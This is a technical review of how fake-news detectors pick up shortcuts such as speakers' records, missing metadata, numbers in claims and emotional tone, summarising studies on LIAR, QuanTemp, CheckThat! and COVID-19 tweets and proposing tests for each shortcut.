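Whether a prior does harm depends on the evidence considered after it, which should be able to outweigh the speaker's record. Suppose 80% of a speaker's checked statements were false, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that a new statement is false. If a search finds evidence that is 20 times likelier when the new statement is true, the odds become 4 to 20, and the probability that it is false drops to about 17%.

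A detector that doesn't search for evidence has only the wording to weigh against the speaker's record. If the record puts the odds of falsity at 4 to 1 and the wording is 1.5 times likelier in a true statement, the odds become 4 to 1.5. The probability of falsity is still 73%, so the detector flags the statement. When the wording is such weak evidence, a lopsided record nearly always determines the verdict.

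The system that Parves and Shill built has no search component. Its two models, a metadata model and BERT, gave probabilities more than 0.3 apart on 385 of the 1,267 test statements. The metadata model was right on 79.2% of these and BERT on 46.5%. Parves and Shill accept that a speaker with a poor record can still make a correct statement, and suggest using such disagreements to choose claims for journalists to check. That seems a better use of the record than letting it decide the verdict.

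Mifsud and colleagues looked at what happens when the record points the wrong way. They scored each speaker by

$$P = 1.5\,(\text{true}-\text{pants on fire})+(\text{mostly true}-\text{false})$$

using the counts of each verdict. From speakers scoring below −15 they took the truthful statements, and from speakers scoring above 4 they took the false ones, 226 statements in all. The network that used only the record then classified them. Their published breakdown has 188 statements from the false end of the scale, all by mostly honest speakers, and the network called 182 of them "mostly true". It also called all 36 of the "true" and "mostly true" statements by habitual liars "false".

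A model that sees only the speaker's record can't do well on this test, because the statements were chosen to contradict that record. The test doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur in practice, but it does show that they hurt people with bad records who are telling the truth and let people with good records get away with falsehoods.

Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) left all metadata out of their detectors in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, even though they knew a speaker's record improves scores on LIAR. Their main reason is that PolitiFact does not pick statements at random, so a detector that relies on the record can fail even for speakers in its training data.

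The two invented politicians from the discussion of fact-checkers' choices both made false statements 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Because of how statements were selected, the odds of falsity in the corpus were 3 to 1 for politician A and 1 to 2 for politician B. These are the right priors for the next statement that editors choose in the same way, which is why a speaker's record works so well on LIAR's own test set. For everything else A says, a detector using these priors would start from odds 12 times too high.

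The record also can't help a detector when a speaker has no history. Pelrine and colleagues give the example of newly created bot accounts, and add that using speakers' records raises ethical issues. Parves and Shill acknowledge that performance may change for new or rarely checked speakers, but neither they nor Mifsud and colleagues report a test on speakers kept out of the training data.

Some "speakers" in LIAR are not people. One example in Wang's paper, a claim that new senators had pledged to end food stamps, lists "Facebook posts" as its speaker. The record for that speaker pools verdicts on unrelated people who posted on the same website, so as a prior it reflects the kind of Facebook post that PolitiFact chose to check.

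### Missing fields and metadata density

Even a missing metadata value can predict the label when true and false texts were collected in different ways. In the extreme case, such as the subject field in ISOT, true and false texts share no values.

In *A Social Media Misinformation Detection Model Integrating Semantic and Twitter Features*, Peng, Lin and Han used training data from a 2025 competition on tweets about the war in Ukraine. The 364 misinformation posts and 34,174 others did not have the same fields, so the team filled the gaps with 0 for numbers and "False" for categories. If the misinformation set had no account ages, for example, every misinformation post would be given an account age of zero, and a detector could separate the sets without using the text.

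The team does not report which fields were missing, and its results suggest that either no such giveaway existed or the model did not find it. On the first test set, which came with full metadata, only 16% of the posts the model flagged were misinformation, and it found 43% of the misinformation. The headline score was a weighted F1 of 0.97, which is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. If about 1% of the test posts were misinformation, as in the training data, a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.98. The second test set contained only text, so the team had to train a separate model for it.

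In LIAR, the party field is "none" for 2,185 statements, about one in six, including those from Facebook posts. "None" is therefore a clue to the type of source, and a detector could learn how often that type gets a bad rating.

Sitaula and colleagues came closer to measuring density itself by counting the authors listed on each article. Fake articles had an average of 0.66 authors (median 0), and true ones had 1.97 (median 2). Articles without a byline were more likely to be fake, while those with exactly one author were split almost evenly. The difference could be real, since hoax sites have reasons to publish anonymously, or it could come from the collection process, if the software that extracted author names worked better on large news sites.

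They then trained classifiers on three features: the number of authors, how many true stories those authors had written before, and how many fake ones. The best reached an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.68 using 23 features of the article's content, such as its length, readability and sentiment. Using all 26 features gave 0.80. But the team did not report a classifier that used the number of authors alone, so these results don't separate its effect from that of the authors' records.

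The same articles show how easily such cues can change direction. Earlier work had treated an "https" address as a possible sign of a trustworthy site, but 14 of the 15 articles with one were fake. The number of links in an article was not a useful cue because only 18 articles contained any.

Researchers often count the links, hashtags and mentions in social media posts. Ajao, Garg and Da Costa-Abreu (2022), in *Exploring Content-Based and Meta-Data Analysis for Detecting Fake News Infodemic*, used all three counts for tweets about COVID-19, along with the text, account age and several other features. Their best classifier reached 93% accuracy on data in which about 70% of the tweets were genuine. Peng and colleagues included the same counts among 24 features. Both studies combined the counts with the text, so their scores can't show how much the counts contributed.

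Sitaula and colleagues cite a study by O'Donovan and others of eight Twitter datasets, in which links, mentions, retweets and tweet length were among the best indicators of credibility. Density therefore plausibly matters, although credibility is not the same as veracity and retweets measure a post's reception. Wu and Hooi's classifier also relied on reception, and it beat eight rumour detectors with only the number and duration of interactions as input.

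Studies that isolate the effect of the amount of metadata are hard to find, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could replace every metadata value with a 1 if the field is filled and a 0 if it is empty, train a classifier on those alone, and compare its score with chance. The same test would work for posts, using only the counts of links, hashtags and mentions. A high score would show only that the corpus contains the shortcut. To test whether a given detector relies on it, the researcher would have to add or remove hashtags and links without changing the claim, and see whether the verdict changes.

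## Numbers and statistics in a claim

A number in a claim is part of what the claim asserts, unlike the speaker's record, so a detector should check it. The number becomes a shortcut when the detector responds to its presence regardless of its value.

Fact-checkers' choice of claims could create that pattern, as it can for speakers' names. A statistic is easier to verify than a general complaint, and if editors mostly pick statistics that look wrong, numerical claims will be false more often in their archives than in ordinary speech. But editors may instead include even plausible figures, because they are quick to verify, and vague claims only when they are outrageous. Numerical claims would then be false less often than the rest of the corpus.

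### How often numerical claims are false

*QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), the main corpus for this question, contains 15,514 claims with quantities or dates, gathered from 45 fact-checking organisations. Of these, 57.9% are false, 18.8% are true and 23.3% are "conflicting", which covers claims that are partly right.

Every claim in QuanTemp contains a number, so the large share of false claims doesn't show that numbers signal falsity, and a detector trained only on this corpus can't learn anything from the presence of a number. Testing for a link requires a comparison with claims that contain no numbers, checked by the same organisations. The nearest figures don't suggest a big difference. Lee and colleagues found that 11% of PolitiFact's claims and 29% of Snopes's were true or mostly true, compared with 19% in QuanTemp. This comparison is rough, since QuanTemp draws on 43 other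 sites as well and files some "mostly true" verdicts under "conflicting". A better one should be possible, because V and colleagues also trained a model on non-numerical claims from the same fact-checkers.

The type of number in a claim is associated with the claim's label. V and colleagues used a classifier to sort the claims into four types, and it was right on 199 of the 250 claims they reviewed by hand.

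| Type | Example | Share of corpus | False, in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Ohio's unemployment rate is 7.2% | 47% | 51% |
| Temporal | A 1974 film inspired an Aerosmith song title | 27% | 74% |
| Interval | Austin homeowners pay $1,300 to $1,400 towards other school districts | 15% | 63% |
| Comparison | One body recorded 20 times more vaccine reactions than another | 11% | 33% |

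The last column follows from the scores of a baseline that always answers "false". If a share $p$ of the claims are false, the baseline's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ on the false claims and zero on the other two labels. Its macro-F1, $M$, is a third of that, so

$$p=\frac{3M}{2-3M}$$

For temporal claims $M$ is 0.2835, which gives 74%.

A detector could therefore learn to associate dates with "false" and comparisons with other verdicts, but this wouldn't help it much. If the test set has the same mix of claim types as the whole corpus, answering "false" to everything except comparisons would separate false claims from the rest with about 61% accuracy, compared with 57% for always answering "false".

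Dates may be associated with false claims because many of them are incidental. The *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025), which covers a later version of the task, counts a claim as numerical if a number is one of the important things to check, even if other things matter too. One example is a claim that a man in a "Justice for Breonna Taylor" shirt killed three men in a bar. If the man wore a different shirt, the claim is false even though the number is correct. Hoaxes about events often include a date, and fact-checkers have little reason to publish a verdict on an event that happened as described.

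In the same overview, about 80% of the Spanish training claims are false, compared with 56% of the Arabic ones. All of these claims contain numbers, so the presence of a number can't explain the gap, which most likely comes from the organisations and posts that supplied the claims.

### Numbers that make a claim more believable

Readers, by contrast, seem to find a statement more credible when it contains a number, whether or not the number is correct. Several papers on numerical fact-checking cite this "numeric-truth effect" to explain why the task matters, but don't measure it themselves. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect helps misinformation spread. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Heil and Pramov, 2025) cites a thesis by Sagara as its source for the effect.

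If numbers persuade people, then people who invent stories have a reason to include them, so false claims in a corpus could contain more numbers. A detector trained on that corpus would learn to associate numbers with falsity, even though readers find them convincing.

General-purpose language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up the readers' habit instead. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found both reactions in the same six models. They wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources estimated a quantity such as customer retention, and one disagreed with the others. That source gave its estimate alone, with a plausible description of its method, or with both the description and statistics. Some of the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, which is far too narrow for a sample of 2,400.

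When asked for a statistical review of one source's claim by itself, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. They identified the impossible confidence interval 95% to 100% of the time, but identified a p-value that was too small for the test that supposedly produced it only 0% to 23% of the time.

In the chat threads, the models were much less critical. The description of the method accounted for most of the shift in their estimates towards the dissenting source. Valid statistics shifted the estimates somewhat further, and impossible ones added about 74% as much as valid ones. How a model treats a number therefore depends heavily on the prompt. A model that objects to everything when asked to review still gives weight to impossible statistics when asked to combine sources.

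A more specific prompt, with a checklist naming the exact statistical checks, helped some models. Reliance on the dissenting source was scored from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source). With the checklist, GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased reliance in both cases. Pradhan and Goley describe the overall result as blanket scepticism, which fits some of the models better than GPT-5.4.

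They also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a model's internal activations, on Qwen and OLMo. In the chat threads, the probes could detect whether statistics were present but not whether they were valid. A model that represents the presence of statistics but not their validity could use their presence as a shortcut, although here it made the models more trusting.

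### What a model sees of a number

A detector can only use a number if preprocessing keeps it. Some pipelines based on word counts delete digits along with punctuation. This makes "unemployment fell to 3.5%" and "unemployment fell to 6%" identical, so the detector cannot learn to tell them apart. Words such as "percent" and "million" would still indicate that the claim had contained a figure.

If the pipeline keeps the digits, each distinct number becomes a separate feature. The number 794 may occur only once in the corpus, so a detector can learn nothing general from it, while 2020 can become a stand-in for whatever was being checked that year. Such a detector can learn the rule "contains a number" only if it has a feature for it, such as a single symbol that replaces every number.

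Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often split long numbers too. A tokenizer that takes three digits at a time from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 12345678 into 123, 456 and 78. The first two tokens are identical although one number is about ten times the other. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 12, 345, 678, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. Earlier research found that splitting from the right helps models with arithmetic.

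Heil and Pramov tried a different treatment of digits on QuanTemp, and the results got worse. With one short piece of evidence per question, macro-F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.45. Nearly all of the drop came from true claims, where F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.16, while F1 on false claims rose from 0.77 to 0.79. Always answering "false" would score about 0.74 on false claims, so the model had little skill on them for the change to improve or harm. Heil and Pramov suspect that poor evidence was the main problem.

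They also plotted embeddings of the claims without the evidence, and the false claims were visibly separate from the others. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can mislead, but something in the wording probably does distinguish QuanTemp's false claims. The difference can't be the presence of a number, since all the claims contain one.

### The CheckThat! results

CheckThat! is an annual competition in which teams build fact-checking systems for the same data. In 2025, one task used QuanTemp for training and new claims for testing. In the English test set, 62% of the claims were false. Of the ten teams that competed in English, only one beat the baseline from the original QuanTemp paper, and the difference does not seem to be statistically significant.

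The scores for individual labels are more informative. Heil and Pramov came fourth with F1 scores of 0.80 on false claims, 0.39 on conflicting ones and 0.38 on true ones. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, reported a macro-F1 of 0.945 on their validation set, although their three label scores average only 0.88. On the test set, macro-F1 was 0.42, with F1 falling from 0.90 to 0.23 on true claims and from 0.93 to 0.73 on false ones. Always answering "false" would score 0.77 on false claims, so the 0.73 doesn't show that the system stayed good at finding them.

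A shortcut would make scores collapse between validation and test, but so would ordinary overfitting or leakage between the training and validation data, and the scores alone can't distinguish these causes. Anik and colleagues suggest the cause was overfitting or a change in the evidence and style of the test claims.

The winning team scored a macro-F1 of 96% in Arabic and 50% in Spanish. The organisers point out that the Arabic task had only two labels. Another possible reason for the gap is the source of the Arabic claims, which came from news outlets, social media and fact-checking sites. If most of the true ones came from news outlets, the system could have learned their style. Running it without the evidence would be a quick way to check.

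The 2026 task also graded reasoning, partly because reasoning models still struggled with numerical claims, as Chungkham, V and colleagues had found in *Think Right, Not More*. Each training claim came with 20 chains of reasoning written by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Teams had to rank the chains and then give a verdict. One measure, Recall@5, is the share of all the chains reaching the correct verdict that a system ranks in its top five.

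Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, reached a macro-F1 of 59.0 and a Recall@5 of 24.8 in English, both out of 100. The Recall@5 is better than it looks, because if 15 of the 20 chains are correct, even a perfect ranking scores only 33. The macro-F1 is harder to interpret because their best model, as they describe it, was given only the claim and each chain's verdict, not the reasoning or the evidence. Such a model can learn only which verdicts tend to go with which kinds of claim, though it also benefits from choosing among verdicts that GPT-4o-mini had already reached.

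Their other system counted the numbers in the claim, the evidence and the chain, and the numbers in the claim that were missing from the chain. Looking for missing numbers is a crude but genuine check, but a count of the claim's numbers could become a shortcut. The system used both, along with ordinary word features, so its results don't show which one mattered.

### Changing the figure and watching the verdict

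A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a figure is to change it. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, did this with 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, each with its evidence. They removed the summaries from the evidence so that models couldn't simply read off the verdict. Then they edited the numbers in six ways:

- writing a number in words, either correctly or 10% too high
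- rounding it and adding "about", or giving a wrong approximation
- replacing it with a range that does or doesn't include it
- replacing it with a random number of the same length
- making a percentage negative
- hiding the digits behind hash marks

On the unedited claims, the main models labelled 92% to 97% of the false claims correctly but only 72% to 87% of the true ones, so they leaned towards "false" even when given the evidence. They detected 79% to 97% of random replacements but were worse at detecting smaller errors. When the wrong number was 10% too high and written in words, GPT-4o-mini detected 57% of the errors and GPT-5 detected 86%. Many models treated a minus sign as a typo.

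Rewording a true claim also changed some verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the original true claims but only 44% after exact figures were replaced with ranges containing the right value. GPT-5's acceptance rate fell from 76% to 73%.

Models scored lowest on claims with hidden digits, and none scored above 26% when given no examples to follow. Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false, which is debatable, because "revenue was #######" doesn't state anything that evidence could refute. Still, instead of rejecting the claims, the models often filled in the number from the evidence and then accepted the claim.

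Examples of altered claims in the prompt made the models more likely to reject both altered and true claims. With such examples, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88% of the negative numbers, up from 59%, but accepted 63% of the unedited true claims, down from 72%.

A follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), reports the clearest shortcut in this area. Qwen3-8B, a small language model fine-tuned on unaltered QuanTemp claims, correctly classified 96% of the true claims and 97% of the false ones. When Aarnes and Setty altered the figures in the true claims, its accuracy on them was 8.7%, because it kept answering "true". Only the figures had changed, so the model must have based its answers on the rest of the claim or on the evidence passage. This is a shortcut by the usual definition, but the model was ignoring the numbers rather than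 treating them as a sign of falsity.

Adding altered claims to the training data raised accuracy on them to 97.7%, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro without any training. The improvement was largest for small changes to the number, which suggests that the model was comparing quantities and not just spotting odd edits. But the comparison it learned was narrow, and when Aarnes and Setty tested it on VitaminC, a dataset where the evidence changes and the claim stays the same, it scored 78%, against 91% for the untrained model. For example, it took "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". In its training data, claims with a figure close to the evidence had usually counted as supported. Training on both datasets brought accuracy to 98% on each.

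A detector that only compares a claim's figures with the evidence can pass a false claim. One false claim in QuanTemp is that families making $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more under a Republican tax plan. The $794 appears in the evidence, but it applies only to 8 million households, about 6.5% of those in the bottom three fifths by income.

### A paired test

None of these experiments isolates the presence of a number, because nearly every version of a claim still contains one. A test that does so would take a claim whose facts are known and write it three ways:

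- exact: "US unemployment was 3.5% in February 2020" (true)
- wrong: "US unemployment was 6% in February 2020" (false)
- vague: "US unemployment was low in February 2020" (true)

The pattern of verdicts then suggests what the detector is doing.

| Exact | Wrong | Vague | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | It checked the figure |
| False | False | True | Any figure pushes it towards "false" |
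| True | True | False | Any figure pushes it towards "true" |
| True | True | True | It ignores the figure or can't compare it |
| False | True | Either | It misreads figures |
| True | False | False | It accepts only a literal match |
| False | False | False | Something else in the claim drives the verdict |

The test needs hundreds of claims, because one claim is weak evidence. Let $e$, $w$ and $v$ be the shares of exact, wrong and vague versions that the detector labels false. The exact and vague versions are both true, so $e-v$ measures the effect of including a figure. The difference $w-e$ measures how well the detector tells a right figure from a wrong one. A detector that treats any figure as a sign of falsity will have a large $e-v$. A detector that is bad at arithmetic will have a small $w-e$, with $e$ and $v$ about equal, and its failures should also depend on the size of the error.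 It may catch 60% in place of 3.5% and miss 3.6%, whereas a detector that reacts to the presence of a figure will treat all three alike.

The test works best on detectors that receive evidence. Text-only detectors can reasonably give "3.5%" a somewhat lower chance of being right than "low", because the more precise claim can be wrong in more ways. A small gap between $e$ and $v$ isn't necessarily a fault for these detectors.

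Aarnes and Setty (2026) ran a test close to this one. The table shows the share of originally true claims that each model labelled false, calculated from their accuracy figures. Each column covers between 139 and 264 claims, because not every edit suited every claim.

| Model | Exact figure | Random wrong figure | Correct "about" figure | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 22% | 90% | 23% | 17% |
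| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 92% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14% | 87% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unaltered claims | 4% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on random wrong figures as well | 5% | 98% | 42% | 59% |

The model trained with random figures (bottom row) rejected figures that differed from the evidence, including many harmless approximations, and it rejected 82% of the true claims in which a range had replaced the figure. Aarnes and Setty write that this training teaches a general "distrust the number" reflex, but that description is broader than the results support, because the model accepted 95% of the true claims with their exact figures.

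For the three models without extra training, replacing the digits with hash marks lowered the share of claims labelled false by about five points. This is about the most direct evidence here that digits push a model slightly towards "false", but it is weak. A hidden number can't contradict the evidence a claim is checked against, which removes one ordinary reason for answering "false", and the hash marks still show that a number belongs there.

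It is well established that many detectors check figures badly and that at least one learned to ignore them. It is much less certain that a number by itself makes a detector more likely to label a claim false. Testing this properly would require training a text-only detector on claims with and without numbers from the same fact-checkers, comparing how often the claims in each group are false, and then running the three versions of each claim through the detector.

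## Emotional wording

A detector cannot check an angry tone against evidence as it can a figure, so the tone can only suggest that a claim is false. Many researchers expect it to be a good sign of falsity because people who invent stories have reasons to make them upsetting. Tests of that idea have given mixed results, and in one large collection of tweets an angry tone was associated with true claims instead.

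### How emotion gets into a detector

The simplest way to measure emotion in a text is to count words. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program whose dictionary sorts more than 4,500 words into categories such as positive emotion, negative emotion and work. A text's score in a category is the share of its words that belong to it. Lutz, Adam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which linguistic cues make people fall for fake news?* that the categories overlap, so "benefits" counts as both a positive word and a work word. A neutral sentence about unemployment benefits therefore gets a higher positive score because of that word.

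Counting emotional words has other flaws. It treats the "happy" in "not happy" as a sign of happiness. The resulting emotion score also partly reflects the topic, since even a calm report of a fatal fire is full of sad words. Other tools give each text a single sentiment score, often from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Newer tools use a language model trained to score anger, fear and other emotions from the whole text.

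A detector built on embeddings can also learn from emotion that no one has explicitly measured. A furious version of a story and a flat one have different embeddings, and the detector will learn to use the difference if it helps separate the labels. Deleting its explicit emotion features therefore doesn't remove emotion from its input.

### Detecting false news from emotion counts alone

The best case for emotional wording as a cue comes from Ghanem, Rosso and Rangel (2018), in *An Emotional Analysis of False Information in Social Media and News Articles*. They collected 31,550 news articles and 152,026 tweets, each labelled as real news, satire, hoax, propaganda or clickbait. Using five word lists that together cover 17 emotions, they counted the words in each text that matched each emotion in each list, and divided each count by the text's length. They trained a random forest to predict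 which of the five labels a text had from these frequencies alone.

| | Articles: accuracy | Articles: macro-F1 | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.1 | 10.2 | 44.1 | 12.2 |
| Random guessing | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 17.8 |
| Emotion counts only | 49.8 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 41.4 |
| Word counts | 73.7 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 57.5 |
| Neural network reading the words | 74.8 | 72.3 | 63.3 | 55.4 |
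| Same network plus emotion counts | 80.7 | 79.4 | 64.8 | 59.7 |

Emotion counts carry some information about the labels. They scored more than twice the macro-F1 of random guessing on both collections, and adding them improved a network that already took the words as input. They still performed much worse than plain word counts.

The labels describe publishers and accounts, not individual claims, and all the satire, hoaxes and propaganda among the articles came from seven unreliable sites. The classifier may therefore have learned the writing style of those sites rather than what distinguishes false claims.

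The result also depends heavily on the type of false news. Among the articles, clickbait was the easiest to recognise. Accuracy on hoaxes, which are written to pass for ordinary news, was only about 4 points better than random guessing. Length may partly explain the success with clickbait, because the clickbait examples were headlines, while the others were article openings of up to 300 words. In a ten-word headline, one emotional word is 10% of the text and most of the 17 emotions score zero, so the emotion counts could be a sign that a text is short.

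Joy was the most informative emotion in both collections. Anger, stereotypically associated with fake news, did not differ significantly between real and false news in either, although samples this large would normally be enough to detect even a small difference.

### Other topics and other years

Lutz and colleagues compared 33 cues, most of them LIWC categories, in 20 real and 20 fake articles that PolitiFact had checked, and found similar frequencies in both groups. This is limited evidence against emotional wording as a cue, because a comparison this small can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a feature of writing style. They also dropped most categories that covered less than 1% of the words, and the 33 cues do not include anger or sadness.

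A much larger comparison shows that the direction of a cue can depend on the topic. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, analysed 41,172 articles on five topics, half from credible publishers and half from others. Emphatic words, a category that includes "really", were more common in the credible articles on health, science and sports, by 0.36 to 0.43 standard deviations, although earlier studies had linked intensifiers and superlatives with unreliable news. Adjectives were more common in the non-credible articles about the economy (by 0.71 standard deviations) but in the credible ones about sports (by 0.43). Francis measured grammar and style and left emotion words for future work, so this is indirect evidence about emotional wording. Still, a detector trained on economic news could learn to treat adjectives as a sign of unreliability, which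 would mislead it on sports news.

The frequency of emotional words varies between corpora on similar subjects. *Linguistic Patterns in Pandemic-Related Content* (2025) reports that false narratives in a COVID-19 corpus used emotional and persuasive words more often than factual content did. Two other health corpora, Constraint and Monkeypox, contained little persuasive language, so a detector that relied on such words would find few of them there.

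The link between negative wording and falsity also changes over time. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, computed sentiment scores for 23,786 PolitiFact statements from 2010 to 2024. In the first five years, false and accurate statements were both close to neutral. In the next five, false statements were more negative than accurate ones. Since 2020 the gap has narrowed because accurate statements have become more negative too.

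These differences are all small. Over the whole period, false statements averaged −0.065 and statements of mixed accuracy −0.026, on a scale from −1 to +1. (The paper gives the same average for accurate statements as for false ones, apparently by mistake, but reports no significant difference between accurate and mixed statements.) The average for all statements fell from −0.006 in the first five years to −0.075 in the last five. That drop is larger than the gap between false and mixed statements, so a detector with a fixed cut-off for negativity would flag more statements over time, whether or not more of them were false.

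Some of the gap may also come from where the statements were made. Social media posts dominate the recent years and tend to be negative and false, while politicians' statements are more neutral and more evenly split between true and false. Schlicht also scored PolitiFact's summary of each claim, which is probably calmer than the original wording. Percentages and dates were somewhat more typical of accurate statements than of false ones, which is a reason to doubt that numbers indicate falsity in PolitiFact's archive.

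### When the angry tweet is the correction

Someone who corrects a falsehood usually repeats its vocabulary, often angrily. An invented example is "Garlic does NOT cure Covid, stop killing people with this rubbish." A text-only detector receives the topic words of a well-known false claim along with very angry wording.

*The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (Micallef, He and colleagues, 2020) examines 155,468 tweets from early in the COVID-19 pandemic about fake cures and the disease's supposed link to 5G networks. Ordinary users wrote 96% of the tweets that refuted false claims, and 67% of the refuting tweets contained no link to evidence. Those tweets used more negative and abusive words and expressed more anger than the ones with links.

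That study covered two topics, and Choi (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. Choi used a search algorithm to find the 100 most relevant tweets for each of 15,374 COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had rated false. A language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another then sorted the tweets. After dropping neutral and ambiguous ones, Choi had 195,922 tweets that supported a false claim and 68,815 that opposed one. A second model scored each tweet for six emotions.

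Choi compared the groups using Cliff's delta. If $s$ is the score of a randomly chosen supporting tweet and $o$ that of a randomly chosen opposing one, then

$$\delta = P(s>o)-P(s<o)$$

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and −1 means that every opposing tweet scores higher than every supporting one. Delta was −0.125 for sadness, −0.098 for anger and −0.097 for disgust, so the tweets opposing misinformation were more negative. The supporting tweets scored slightly higher on surprise, with a delta of 0.058.

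These effects are small. If we ignore ties, a delta of −0.098 means that the opposing tweet in a pair is angrier about 55% of the time. ROC-AUC equals $(1+\delta)/2$, so using the anger score to find misinformation among these tweets would give an ROC-AUC of about 0.45, a little worse than guessing. Even a random forest with all 23 of Choi's features, including tweet length, follower counts and toxicity scores, separated the two groups with 62% accuracy when they were equal in size.

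Even a small effect in the wrong direction makes the cue harmful. Suppose 40% of tweets supporting misinformation and 50% of those opposing it are angry, which gives a delta of −0.1. In the proportions Choi found, 740 of every 1,000 tweets would support misinformation and 260 would oppose it.

| | Supports misinformation | Opposes misinformation | Share that is misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 740 | 260 | 74% |
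| Angry (flagged) | 296 | 130 | 69% |
| Not angry (left up) | 444 | 130 | 77% |

A platform that removed every angry tweet would delete half the corrections but only 40% of the misinformation, so users would see a higher proportion of misinformation than before. Choi similarly warns that moderation based on negative emotion may silence the people who push back.

One reason for caution about the result is that the tweets all date from 2020 and 2021 and concern one subject. Choi also excluded neutral tweets, so the comparison leaves out ordinary accurate news, which may well be calmer than either group. The labels come from a model that was right on 83% of its test examples, and its errors may not be random. Part of its training data came from FEVER, where Schuster and colleagues found that phrases such as "did not" predict refuted claims. If the model tends to label negative phrasing as opposition,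 and the emotion model labels the same phrasing as anger, some of the difference between the groups would be an artefact. Micallef and colleagues also found angry rebuttals, using a different pipeline with a classifier trained on hand-labelled tweets, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### "Fact-checking" or "gut-checking"

Detectors that read evidence should be less vulnerable to tone, because they can judge a claim by its evidence instead. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested whether such detectors do this. They took 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from the MultiFC collection. The evidence for each claim was the top ten snippets from a Google search for it, excluding results from the site that had checked it. They trained each of three types of model on the claims alone, the snippets alone and both together.

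A model that reasons from evidence to claim should do best when given both, but the models tested mostly did not. On PolitiFact, the language model BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.282 with only the claim, 0.359 with only the evidence snippets and 0.292 with both. On Snopes, its three scores were nearly equal, at 0.312, 0.321 and 0.313. The simpler models gained little or nothing from adding the claim to the snippets.

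A model given only the snippets isn't told which claim it is classifying. Hansen and colleagues note that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same pages. The model can still do better than chance if searches for false claims tend to return a different kind of text. That difference may be unrelated to emotion, since a search for a PolitiFact claim could still return a debunking by another fact-checking site.

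Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, a follow-up with the same main title, asked whether the models were "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". They suspected that emotion and style in the snippets were giving the label away. They kept the same two sets of claims and the BERT model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained BERT on the unaltered text, once with the claim and snippets and once with the snippets alone.
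2. They altered the text to remove signals of emotion, sentiment and style. One alteration kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Others removed stop-words, cut words down to their stems, or replaced a negated word with its opposite, so that "I am not happy" became "I am sad". They tried many combinations.
3. They used another neural network to paraphrase the text in a more formal or a more informal style.
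4. In a separate test they did the reverse and gave BERT extra emotion information. One version counted the words for eight emotions, and another added up their intensities. "Interrupt" and "rage" are both anger words, for example, but they score 0.333 and 0.911.
5. Each time, they subtracted the snippets-only score from the score with both inputs. A positive difference means that the claim helped.

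The table shows their best results, with the snippets-only scores calculated from the published differences.

| | Snopes: claim and snippets | Snopes: snippets only | PolitiFact: claim and snippets | PolitiFact: snippets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.320 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives only | 0.340 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.307 |
| Stop-words removed | 0.304 | 0.261 | 0.303 | 0.326 |
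| Both of these steps | 0.312 | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.293 |
| Informal paraphrase | 0.332 | 0.304 | – | – |
| Emotion intensities added | 0.344 | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.333 |
| Emotion word counts added | 0.324 | 0.327 | 0.310 | 0.343 |

Kelk and colleagues compared models given both the claim and the snippets with models given only the snippets. On Snopes, keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives changed the difference (the score with the claim minus the score without it) from −0.003 to +0.046. On PolitiFact, the snippets alone always scored higher, although combining two of the preprocessing steps narrowed the gap from 0.038 to 0.003.

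Kelk and colleagues conclude that the models relied on style and tone. Reliance on style is plausible, at least for Snopes. The evidence for reliance on emotional tone is much weaker, because the alterations don't target emotion. "Outrageous", "disaster" and "destroy" all survive a filter that keeps nouns, verbs and adjectives, while stop-words such as "the" and "of" carry hardly any emotion. The filter mostly removes function words and adverbs, so it tests for dependence on phrasing.

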